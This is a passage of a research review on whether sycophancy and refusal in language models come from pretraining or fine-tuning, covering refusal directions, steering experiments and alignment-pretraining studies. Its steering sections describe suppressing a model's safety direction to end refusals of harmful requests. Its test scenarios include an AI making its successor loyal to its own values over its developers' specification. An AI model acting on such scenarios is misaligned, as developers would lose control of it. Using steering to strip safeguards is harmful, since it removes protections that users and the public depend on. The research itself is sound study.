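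The high figure for DPO is partly expected, since the reinforcement learning that followed changed the model little. The low figure for the base model is more informative because it indicates that post-training largely determines which questions a model gives way on, even when the base model gives way as much as its chat version on average.

### Whether pretraining or preferences can take the credit

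None of these studies used base models known to be free of assistant data. The base models that Yao and colleagues call pretrained include Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, and one of the lineages Yang and colleagues tested starts from Olmo 3 Base. All three models had instructions in their training data, so finding a behaviour in them does not show that they learned it from ordinary human writing.

Better evidence about deference to a claim in the prompt comes from earlier in training. According to Huang and Cai, *Learning to be fooled* (2026) tracked the effect of a suggested answer through OLMo 2's pretraining and found that it appeared within a few billion tokens, long before mid-training. Ordinary text often states an answer and then repeats it, so next-token prediction alone could plausibly teach this deference. Yao and colleagues found a large difference in models' tendency to give way to a bare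 objection, which is hard to attribute to contamination because contamination would normally shrink the difference.

The argument that sycophancy comes from SFT rather than preference training has a different weakness. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced models, themselves trained on preferences, wrote much of the SFT data. Suppose preference training makes a teacher model agree with 40 per cent of users' mistakes. A student trained to imitate its responses could reach 40 per cent during SFT, and its own DPO stage might then add only 2 percentage points. Someone comparing the student's checkpoints would attribute almost all of its sycophancy to SFT, although the teacher had learned it from preference training.

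As a first check, Yang and colleagues scored a public human preference dataset along their sycophancy direction, and it scored lower than both the SFT and preference data of all three models. But the direction also responds to cheerful text, so this result can't show whether preferences caused the sycophancy in the teachers. Their practical point holds in either case, because developers choose which models write the SFT data, and changing only the preference stage would not remove those models' responses.

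Older experiments could help separate the effects of SFT from preferences inherited from a preference-trained teacher. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made PaLM more sycophantic. If they used instruction data that predates ChatGPT, such as Flan, their result would show that SFT can increase sycophancy without such a teacher.

### Separate conclusions for each behaviour

Language models begin deferring to answers stated in the prompt during pretraining. This behavior appears early in OLMo 2's training, and every base model that Yao and colleagues tested showed it. Post-training often gives the user's opinion more weight, but chat models can still change their answers less often than base models because they are more confident in them.

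When 7B and 8B models answer questions with several options, their tendency to give up an answer after an objection that names no other answer comes mostly from post-training. SFT is enough to produce this tendency, and later preference training can increase or reduce it. In Olmo 3, a similar behaviour appears as early as mid-training, at least on two-option questions, so the data used in a training stage matters more than the stage's name. When the objection names another answer, some base models already give up their answer often, and most post-training recipes make this much more common.

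Agreement with users' opinions was above chance in all three base models that Yang and colleagues tested, and it rose further by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It is unclear how much of the initial agreement comes from ordinary text, especially since OpenAI's older base models barely showed it. Preference training raised agreement by 7.2 points in Tülu 3 and by little or nothing in the other two lineages.

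Validating users and avoiding direct advice increased most between the base and SFT checkpoints, so a model's own preference training is not the main cause of these social behaviours. Preference training could still be the main cause in the models that wrote the SFT responses, but their developers have not released the checkpoints needed to test this.

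## Whether refusal is learned in fine-tuning

Refusal seems the easiest of the four behaviours to credit to fine-tuning, because developers deliberately train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) call refusal "a behavior developed exclusively during fine-tuning, rather than pre-training". Their main finding is that a chat model's refusals depend on one direction in its activations. But they report in an appendix that this direction is already present in base models, even though those models do not refuse. The popular claim that fine-tuning creates the direction therefore goes further than the paper does.

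### A difference between two averages

To find a refusal direction, researchers give a model $n$ harmful requests $x_i$ and $m$ harmless requests $z_j$. They record the activations $h$ at one layer and one token position, average them for each group, and subtract:

$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}h(z_j)$$

The refusal direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. If activations contained only two numbers, rather than hundreds or thousands, and the averages were (6, 2) and (2, 1), the direction would be (4, 1). To test whether refusal depends on this direction, researchers change the activations along it and observe whether the model refuses more or less often. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depended on the direction in all 13 chat models they tested, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

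"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" classes the Qwen and Yi models among its 13 as aligned by fine-tuning, and the Gemma and Llama models as aligned by preference optimization. The refusal direction appeared in both groups, so preference optimization does not seem to be necessary for it.

The formula captures any average difference between the two sets of requests. A chat model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and almost none of the harmless ones, so the difference could represent recognizing harm, deciding to refuse, or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that token position distinguishes the two. Activations at the last token of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template markup that follows the request clustered by whether the model refused. A base model could therefore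 have a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests without using it to refuse.

The chat template's markup also affects refusal. Omitting the markers after the request lowered Llama 2 7B Chat's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100 to 85.3 per cent, and Llama 3 8B Instruct's from 96.0 to 58.9 per cent. A base model tested without its family's chat template lacks the same cues.

### Refusals in three base models

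In September 2024, researchers tested the assumption that base models do not refuse harmful requests. They gave 100 such requests to the base versions of Qwen1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and to a chat model made from each. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48 per cent of the harmful requests on average, and the chat models 90 per cent. Both groups refused only 3 per cent of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

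Every base model received a prompt that labelled the next turn as the assistant's, using the family's chat template for Qwen and a slightly altered one for Gemma. Vicuna 7B, the chat model for LLaMA 1, normally receives a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that describes a helpful and polite assistant. The researchers left this out for the LLaMA 1 base to avoid suggesting the role to the model. The LLaMA 1 base and Vicuna therefore differ in their prompts as well as their weights.

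They also extracted a direction from each base and chat model, using 32 pairs of requests. In Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2, the direction from the chat model also controlled refusal in the base model. Strengthening a refusal direction raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests to more than 88 per cent and made them refuse harmless requests too. The researchers concluded that, in these two families, chat fine-tuning had reinforced a mechanism the base model already used.

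This shows that the mechanism predates post-training, but not that it came from ordinary text. Google trained Gemma 2 and Alibaba trained Qwen1.5 after ChatGPT's release. Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text for unsafe content, and Qwen1.5's pretraining text probably contained instructions. Several readers raised these objections in the comments, and the researchers added the lack of information about the training data to their limitations.

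### Base models from before ChatGPT

LLaMA 1 was a control in the experiment. Meta collected all of its web text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and its other sources, such as books and code, were unlikely to contain refusals by ChatGPT. The LLaMA 1 base model still refused about half of the harmful requests. It must have refused far fewer of the harmless ones, because the three models refused an average of 3 per cent of those, so none of them can have refused much more than 9 per cent.

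The Gemma and Qwen base models often refused in much the same way as their chat versions, but LLaMA 1 tended to give a short, blunt statement, whereas Vicuna gave long moral explanations. When the researchers strengthened the direction taken from the LLaMA 1 base, the model often refused harmless requests by claiming that it did not understand or was not capable. They called these "incompetent refusals".

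The refusal directions in Vicuna and its base model, LLaMA 1, also matched less well. Vicuna's direction could make the base model refuse more often, so the base model had some way of turning that signal into a refusal. But the base model's ordinary refusals did not measurably depend on either direction, and Vicuna's refusals depended on its own direction but not on the base model's.

This contrast may be misleading for two reasons. LLaMA 1 is a weak model that sometimes repeats the instruction instead of answering, so the difference could come from its lack of skill rather than the age of its data. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which is where its long explanations come from. A chat model trained on blunt refusals might have looked much more like the LLaMA 1 base.

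One commenter suspected that the base models had secretly had some safety training, and suggested testing Pythia, whose training data is public. One of the four researchers then tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a text collection published in 2020. It refused 13 per cent of harmful requests when the prompt used plain labels for the user and the assistant, and 100 per cent when Vicuna's system prompt was added, although many of those refusals were claims of incompetence.

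One short description of an assistant raised Pythia's refusal rate by 87 percentage points, from 13 to 100 per cent. That is about twice the average difference between the base and chat models in the main experiment. The 100 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the researcher did not give a rate for harmless requests, and the description may have made Pythia decline nearly everything. The 13 per cent figure is better evidence that a base model with no chatbot text can refuse, though it is much lower than LLaMA 1's rate.

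Like Pythia and LLaMA 1, the base version of Llama 2 7B is an old model that refuses some requests, as Qi and colleagues had already found. Its training text ends in September 2022.

#### Counting phrases

With 100 requests, a measured rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and three models are too few to generalise about base models. The researchers warned against relying on the exact rates because small changes to a prompt can change a base model's output considerably.

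Phrase matching misses some refusals and counts some compliant responses as refusals. A base model that replies "That's illegal" has refused without using any of the listed phrases, while one that starts with "I'm sorry" may go on to comply. Arditi and colleagues note that phrase matching also ignores whether a response is coherent or harmful, so they had a second model judge harmfulness. The four researchers read some responses themselves as a check.

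Incompetent refusals are harder to classify. The harmful requests came from a safety benchmark, and the harmless ones from a set of everyday instructions, such as listing the benefits of yoga. Someone who has never built a weapon could truthfully say that they do not know how, but could still list some benefits of yoga. A base model that continues text in this person's voice would refuse far more harmful requests than harmless ones, even if harm played no part in its prediction. The low refusal rate on harmless requests therefore doesn't show that LLaMA 1 refused the harmful ones because they were harmful. A better control would be harmless requests that most people could not fulfil either.

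### What could have taught base models to refuse

Chatbot text collected from the web could plausibly explain refusals in Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5, because they sound like a chatbot's. It cannot explain refusals in LLaMA 1 or Pythia, and it doesn't predict refusal rates very well. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used similar plain labels to test the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on much newer web text. The model refused 21 per cent of harmful requests, less than half of LLaMA 1's rate. If leaked chatbot text were the main cause, the newer model should have refused more, although the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different requests.

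Instruction data can teach refusal only if some of the responses in it are refusals. There is little reason to expect a model to learn refusal from the Flan tasks in Olmo 3's mid-training mix. Alibaba's instruction data may have included refusals, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

Safety filtering could also raise a model's refusal rate by removing examples of compliance. One commenter proposed it as the main explanation for Gemma 2, then withdrew the comment after considering LLaMA 1. Later experiments confirm that pretraining data can make a base model safer. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), before any instruction tuning, attempts to get harmful content from a base model succeeded 44 per cent of the time after standard pretraining and 11 per cent after pretraining designed for safety. The safer pretraining also used tags marking harmful text, so the difference is not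 due to filtering alone.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested adding short reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, the rate of unsafe completions on a set of harmful passages fell from 9.89 per cent to 2.92 per cent with one version of the method and 1.01 per cent with another. These figures don't measure refusal, because a model can also fail to produce harmful text by changing the subject or because it never learned the relevant facts.

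The remaining explanation is that base models learn to refuse from ordinary human writing. People often turn each other down, and assistants, real or fictional, sometimes object to what an employer asks. Labeling the next speaker as an assistant can lead the model to predict what such a person would say. One commenter remarked that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman". One of the four researchers later guessed that the main source was the many people online who write that they can't help because they don't know how, which would account for the incompetent refusals.

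This is the only one of the four explanations that covers both LLaMA 1 and Pythia, and it fits Pythia's response to the system prompt. But it is compatible with the others. Gemma 2 could have learned from human writing that assistants sometimes refuse, and then from chatbot text how they usually phrase it, while filtering made both kinds of refusal more common relative to compliance. How much each contributed is unknown, because no experiment has varied them separately in the same base model.

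#### Differences that appear only after DPO

Pretraining data can also affect refusal in ways that a test of the base model would miss. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes six versions of a model that differed in the data used late in pretraining. Their refusal rates were within a few points of one another after the same SFT but diverged after the same DPO, when the version pretrained on safety data refused harmful requests most consistently.

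By the earlier formula, the chat gap was close to zero after SFT but not after DPO. A researcher who saw only one of the six lineages would attribute the whole change in refusal during the DPO stage to DPO, although part of it depended on the base model. The comparison used only one DPO run per lineage, so the exact differences are uncertain.

### Applying a base model's direction to a chat model

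The four researchers had mainly tested whether a chat model's direction works in its base, and Du and colleagues tested the reverse. They extracted directions from the Llama 3.1 8B base, from the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint trained from it, and from Meta's own chat version. Out of 100 harmful requests, the base refused 21, the SFT checkpoint 99 and Meta's chat version 98, so SFT alone was enough to make refusal almost universal.

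The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with both of the others. Du and colleagues then tried to induce refusals of harmless requests, using either a chat model's own direction or its base's. They repeated this for Qwen1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, two of the models from the September 2024 experiment. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests refused:

| Model | No intervention | Own direction | Base model's direction |
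|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | 3 | 68 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | 2 | 75 | 9 |

They conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base's direction transfers poorly. This describes Gemma and Meta's chat model well but is too strong for Qwen. There, the base's direction was about 40 per cent as effective as the chat model's own at inducing refusals, and nearly as effective in the opposite test, of whether existing refusals depended on it. In the Tülu checkpoint, the base's direction induced refusals easily but had no effect on existing ones.

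Du and colleagues suggest that DPO may have made Meta's chat model less prone to refuse than the Tülu SFT checkpoint. Their comparison cannot test this, because Meta did not start from that checkpoint. The two models share a base but had different SFT data, so either DPO or the SFT data could explain the gap between 85 and 8 per cent.

The low similarity may also reflect how the directions were extracted rather than an effect of training. For each model, the researchers chose the layer and token position where the direction worked best. All three Llama directions came from layer 11, but the base model's came from the fourth-to-last token of the prompt, the SFT model's from the second-to-last and Meta's from the last. The templates also differed. If harmfulness and refusal are easiest to read at different positions, directions taken from different positions may differ even when the mechanism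 is the same.

In the same study, directions that separate true from false statements were very similar in the three Llama models, and the base model's direction steered the chat models about as well as their own did. Post-training therefore had not rearranged the activations so much that no direction could transfer. But the truthfulness tests gave every model the same kind of prompt and used the same position, which makes a match more likely. For Gemma, the base and chat refusal directions also came from the same layer and position, yet transfer failed, and that failure is harder to attribute to the measurement.

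These results are compatible with those from September 2024. A chat model's direction can trigger refusals in a base model that can already write them, while the base model's direction may mostly represent the topic of harmful requests, and topic alone doesn't determine whether the chat model refuses. If so, the term "shared direction" is accurate only for transfer from the chat model to the base model.

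In the base versions of both Llama 3.1 and LLaMA 1, each model's refusals hardly depended on the direction extracted from that model. LLaMA 1 was trained before ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 after it, so the age of the data is unlikely to be the whole reason LLaMA 1 differed from Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5.

### More than one refusal direction

Later research has also questioned whether a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark paper on safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal in the same model.

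Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared refusals made for different reasons, using 11 sets of requests that models decline or should decline. These included requests for help with crimes, requests beyond a model's abilities, and questions too incomplete to answer. In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different sets typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost unrelated. Directions for safety refusals were more like one another than like those for inability or missing information.

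Strengthening any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how it refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for more context. Suppressing the safety direction mostly ended the refusals of harmful requests, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests that involved inability or missing information.

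This could explain the odd result for LLaMA 1. If that model refuses mainly by claiming it can't do the task, its refusals may depend on a direction for inability, and a test along the safety direction would detect little. The four researchers had suggested something similar. The explanation is untested because Joad and colleagues studied only chat models.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an account of why chat models come to rely on so few directions. Refusals in training data often begin with the same words. If $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$, a measure called stable rank gives the effective number of different openings:

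$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

When nearly all refusals begin alike, training pushes the activations for very different harmful requests in nearly the same way. The stable rank, a measure of effective dimension, is 1.25 if 80 per cent of refusals begin with "I" and 4 if four openings are equally common. In the OLMo 2 1B chat model, the changes produced by training steps on similar openings partly aligned with the refusal direction. In further experiments, refusals with more varied openings tended to rely less on one direction.

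The account is based on a single small model, but it fits the other evidence. People refuse in many ways, so a base model trained only on human writing might have no single direction for refusal. Thousands of chatbot refusals with the same opening in the training data might produce one. Comparing the openings of LLaMA 1's refusals with those of Gemma 2's would be an easy first check.

### The behaviour, the direction and the style

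Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests before any fine-tuning, even when their training data contains no chatbot text, although some of these refusals may express inability rather than an objection. The rate varies so much with the prompt that a single figure for a base model is not very informative. Fine-tuning still accounts for most of a typical chat model's refusals. In the Llama 3.1 lineage, SFT raised the refusal rate by 78 percentage points, and the true effect is probably larger if the base model had already learned some refusals from assistant data. The model reached that level without preference training, though a preference-trained model may have written some of the SFT responses.

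The evidence does not show that fine-tuning creates the internal refusal direction from nothing, or that it only strengthens an existing one. Base models already separate harmful from harmless requests, and in two model families the direction found in the chat model also controls refusals in the base model. But both of those base models may be contaminated, and directions taken from base models mostly work poorly in chat models. The only pair whose base model predates ChatGPT had the weaker match, but the model was so limited that this result could have other causes.

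Style is the feature of base models' refusals most likely to come from assistant data in their training text. The LLaMA 1 and Pythia base models refused bluntly or claimed incompetence, while the newer Gemma and Qwen base models often declined the way chatbots do. Researchers judged this difference by reading the responses, not by measuring style. Still, an apologetic refusal from a base model is better evidence of what its training text contained than of what pretraining on human writing produces.

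## Study designs that separate pretraining from post-training

Comparing successive checkpoints in a lineage, as Yang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues did for sycophancy, shows what each later stage adds to one base. It can't show how a base without assistant data would have behaved before or after the same post-training. These are the two missing terms in the bias formula, $f(B_0)$ and $f(P(B_0))$. Some study designs estimate one or both, and they require anything from a few fine-tuning runs to pretraining several models from scratch.

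### Checkpoints saved before mid-training

The easiest substitute for a clean base model is an earlier checkpoint from the same pretraining run. Arcee AI released one for Trinity Large, a model with about 398 billion parameters, of which roughly 13 billion are active per token. According to its model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, the company saved this checkpoint after 10 trillion tokens, before lowering the learning rate and without using any instruction data. Trinity-Large-Base comes from the same run after 17 trillion tokens.

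The two checkpoints share an architecture and their first 10 trillion tokens. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* reports that the company then trained the model on 7 trillion more, in phases of 4 and 3 trillion. The difference between the checkpoints would equal the base gap, $f(B_c)-f(B_0)$, if instruction data were the only later change, but it also includes any effect of the longer training. Longer training teaches a model more facts, and a model that knows an answer will probably stick to it more firmly and vary it less, whatever form the extra text takes.

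The falling learning rate is another confound. Arcee kept the rate constant for most of the run. At a high constant rate, each batch of text moves the weights a long way, partly in response to that batch's peculiarities. Lowering the rate lets these fluctuations average out, so predictions usually improve even if the kind of text stays the same. This alone could cause a change in calibration or variety between TrueBase and Base.

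To isolate the effect of instruction data, Arcee would have to continue training from TrueBase twice, with the same number of tokens and the same fall in learning rate, and include instructions in only one of the runs. Bilibili did something close to this with its 1.9-billion-parameter model, but it would be expensive at Trinity's size. Arcee says its whole effort, which produced four models, cost $20 million, and pretraining Trinity Large took 33 days on 2,048 GPUs. Outside researchers can test the released pair, but even storing one of these models takes about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

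A smaller option is Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*, a 26-billion-parameter checkpoint saved before Arcee lowered the learning rate. Arcee does not say whether the checkpoint's 8.8 trillion training tokens included instructions.

TrueBase may also have been trained on text written by language models. Arcee's data partner, DatologyAI, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the 17-trillion-token dataset, largely by rephrasing. The last two training phases, which came after TrueBase, hold only 7 trillion tokens, so if Arcee used all the synthetic text, at least a trillion tokens of it went into TrueBase. The checkpoint is therefore better suited to studying instruction data than to testing whether base models have learned to write like chatbots.

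TrueBase is a capable model. It solved 80.4 per cent of GSM8K problems with eight worked examples in the prompt, so a surprising result would be harder to attribute to a lack of ability than it was for LLaMA 1. Arcee's published scores cover mathematics, code, general knowledge and similar abilities, but none of the four behaviours.

A dense series of checkpoints reduces both confounds, because less changes between neighbouring checkpoints than between the ends of a long run. This let Huang and Cai link Olmo 3's jump in capitulation to the start of mid-training, though that stage introduced mathematics and code along with the instructions.

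### Pretraining the same model on different text

Pretraining several models from scratch lets researchers control the training text. Akter and colleagues did this with reasoning data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did it with text about AI systems, to test whether training on text about misbehaving AIs makes a model more likely to misbehave.

The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of general web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. The Unfiltered model was trained on the original web text. For the Filtered model, other documents from the same corpus replaced the 9.3 per cent of pretraining documents that matched a blocklist of AI-related terms. The other two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of all tokens. One model's synthetic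 documents described AIs that behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AIs that behaved well.

To test the models, they used 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and podcasts. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, so those questions test whether an effect generalizes. These are the percentages of misaligned choices before post-training:

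| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about aligned AIs | 9 | 6 |

Both synthetic sets contained the same amount of model-written text, so the difference between 51 and 9 per cent must come from what the documents describe. Removing text about AI also helped, but far less than adding good examples did.

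#### What survived SFT and DPO

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, modelled on Olmo 3's. It consisted of SFT on 2.15 million conversations, with some multiple-choice practice added, followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. After this training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the Unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action on 34 per cent of the article questions, compared with 9 per cent for the model pretrained on text about aligned AIs.

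The gap between these two models was 36 points before post-training and 25 points after it, so about 69 per cent of it survived. If $\rho$ is the surviving share of a base gap, the bias in a before-and-after comparison becomes

$$\text{bias}=(\rho-1)\times\text{base gap}$$

The earlier assumption that post-training erases the starting point is the case where $\rho$ is 0, and the bias shrinks as $\rho$ approaches 1. Here the base gap is −36 points, which gives a bias of +11. Post-training appears to lower misalignment by 11 points in the Unfiltered model and by none in the other. (The added system prompt may account for some of the 11 points.)

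Persistence thus makes comparisons within a lineage more accurate but comparisons between finished chat models less accurate. If two companies had released these two models without describing their pretraining data, most observers would have attributed the 25-point difference to better safety training, even though the SFT and DPO were identical.

Researchers also cannot correct for persistence with a single value of $\rho$, because post-training affected the models differently. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs scored 6 points above the Unfiltered model before post-training and below it afterward. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to descriptions of a bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. Without a system prompt, the model trained on the aligned documents became slightly more misaligned during post-training, so a researcher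 who compared only that model before and after would have concluded that post-training did harm. Tice and colleagues attribute the increase to the safety examples, which mostly concerned misuse and toxic content rather than deception or power-seeking.

#### Adding the documents late

Tice and colleagues also trained versions with the synthetic documents added only during mid-training, roughly the last tenth of the run, or in an extra billion tokens at the end. In base models, these late additions changed behaviour more than documents spread over the whole run, despite using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After post-training, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for the model trained on them only in the extra billion tokens. Late documents about misaligned AIs also caused a lasting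 increase in misalignment, unlike those spread over the whole run.

This matters for assistant data because developers most often add it during mid-training. It also reduces the compute the design requires. Each full run took about 20,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. If processor time is proportional to tokens, repeating only the mid-training would take about 1,800 hours, and training on just the extra billion tokens would take about 40. A university group could start from a public checkpoint and vary the last part of training.

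The study by Tice and colleagues has several limitations. They trained one model per condition, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. The questions offer only two options, and the synthetic documents for the article questions closely resemble the test. Post-training included no reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The documents describe how AIs behave, while most assistant data consists of instructions and answers, so the share of the effect that survives post-training could be quite different for calibration or variety.

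### Exchanging the fine-tuning data of two bases

Researchers who can't pretrain a model can vary the post-training instead. The simplest design is to train one base in several ways, as the Allen Institute did when it ran reinforcement learning directly on Olmo 3 Base alongside its other routes. Because the base is the same, any difference between the finished models comes from post-training. In the 7B lineages, Huang and Cai found that the Instruct route lowered capitulation and the Think route raised it. However, researchers can't tell from a single base how much the result depends on which base they used.

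In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B on Flan, an older instruction collection, and on Tulu 2, a set of user–assistant dialogues. They repeated each of the four combinations of model and dataset with three random seeds, which gave 12 models. For each model, they measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in the question shifts the answer. Each bias score runs from −1 to 1 and compares answers to a question with and without the element that should trigger the bias.

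If the fine-tuning data determined these biases, models trained on the same data would have similar scores. If the base did, models from the same base would. Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and tried both groupings. One of their measures, the silhouette score, uses a model's average distance $a$ to others in its group and its average distance $b$ to the other group:

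$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap completely.

| Grouping | Silhouette score | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |

Models from the same base were about 11 per cent closer together than models from different bases, while models with the same fine-tuning data were 4 per cent closer than models with different data. The base therefore mattered more, but the groups still overlapped a lot (silhouette score 0.104). When the researchers used separate scores for 200 scenarios per bias, grouping by base again scored higher than grouping by fine-tuning data (0.066 against 0.034).

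Their most useful result for base-versus-chat studies concerns belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. After exchanging the fine-tuning data, most models kept the direction typical of their base. Fine-tuning therefore made the bias visible, but its direction depended largely on something in the base model that was not apparent from the base's own score. A before-and-after comparison would miss this and attribute both changes to the fine-tuning data.

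This experiment can't identify which property of the base model matters, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training objective as well as in pretraining text. Itzhak and colleagues also used LoRA to save computation. This method trains a small set of added weights and may keep a model closer to its base than full fine-tuning does. To address both limitations, they examined models that other people had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are more alike, and again found that grouping the models by base worked better. The fine-tuning recipes for those models were not controlled, so this check is only supporting evidence.

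The design needs a dozen fine-tuning runs and no pretraining, and it could help answer the question that the sycophancy studies left open. Researchers could fine-tune two base models separately on two datasets, one with instructions written before ChatGPT and one with responses from a preference-trained teacher model. If the second dataset made both models much more sycophantic than the first did, that would support the idea that SFT passes on what the teacher learned from preferences.

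### Giving every model the same practice

Another approach is to give all the base models more training on the kind of task being tested, because they have already had different amounts of it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned each of their 56 base models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions, or 600,000 mathematics problems, in three passes. This removed the newer models' lead over older ones, as described earlier, and the apparent superiority of some model families.

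They tested the method on the gap they had recreated by fine-tuning only some of the older models. When they gave both groups the full practice, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test. The adjustment therefore removes a difference in exposure when that is the only difference between the groups.

Some claims that abilities appear suddenly as model size increases also weakened. Models below a certain size often score at chance on a test, and above that size scores begin to climb. With more training on the task, this jump gradually disappeared, and smaller models showed the ability too.

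The method takes little computation compared with pretraining. It estimates how well models do after equal preparation, and the result is reliable only if the models get enough practice to outweigh what they had before. Tice and colleagues found that identical post-training left a large gap between models, probably because little of it concerned the choices they tested.

Equal practice works best for measuring abilities. For the four behaviours considered here, it has a more basic problem, because it can overwrite what the researcher wants to measure. Training every base model on labelled exam questions would make them equally familiar with the format, but it would also calibrate them, as it did for the chat models whose calibration Xiao and colleagues repaired. Similarly, if every base model were trained to refuse, the researcher would learn little about which of them refused beforehand.

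### Models trained only on old text

LLaMA 1 and Pythia were useful for studying refusal because their training text predates ChatGPT. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) relied on OpenAI's davinci-002 for a similar reason, since newer base models such as Llama and Mistral may have learned from other models' outputs. Researchers can reuse old models for free, but each differs from modern ones in many ways at once.

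Newly trained models with early cutoffs offer more control. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes monthly checkpoints for 2013 to 2024, each trained only on web text available by its date, at sizes of up to 4 billion parameters. Researchers could check whether chatbot-like refusals are more frequent in checkpoints from after ChatGPT's release than in those from before it. The web changed in other ways over those years, so a gradual rise would be weaker evidence of ChatGPT's influence than a sharp one. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) applies the date limit to the instruction data as well. Both projects aim at forecasting, where a model trained on text from after the forecast date would have an unfair advantage.

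#### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

The largest of the historical models is probably talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation.

The twin makes talkie more useful than an old model on its own, but the two models' training data differ in far more than chatbot text. The historical text contains no web forums or programming, and it comes from scanned pages. In a controlled test, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Cleaning the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70 per cent. Talkie can also give some details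 of the Second World War and the United Nations, presumably because its training data included misdated documents or later editions. This later text does little harm to a study of refusal as long as it included no chatbot conversations.

Post-training reintroduced modern influence. Levine and colleagues began with SFT on instructions and responses they made from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then used DPO on talkie's own responses, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round of SFT used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

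After the training stage with the AI judge, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters was "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists of tips common in chatbot answers. The base model could presumably write lists already, since old manuals contain them, but it had no chatbot text to imitate. Although this is an anecdote rather than a measurement, it is one of the few cases in which preference training produced a chatbot habit in a model whose base could hardly have learned it from assistant data.

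*Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, includes the base and instruction-tuned versions of talkie. When models wrote freely, the instruction-tuned version did better overall than the base, but every model's writing had at least traces of a style common to language models. Claude's part in training the instruction-tuned talkie is an obvious possible cause of that style in its writing.

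Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, went further to keep modern language out of post-training. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913. Every response in its SFT data comes from a historical passage and may use only words from that passage and a short list of function words. In one dataset of 1,000 examples, Claude Opus wrote the instructions and people reviewed them. In the other, which has 287,860 examples, a fine-tuned version of TypewriterLM wrote the instructions. A modern language model still filtered the examples, so its preferences could have influenced the data.

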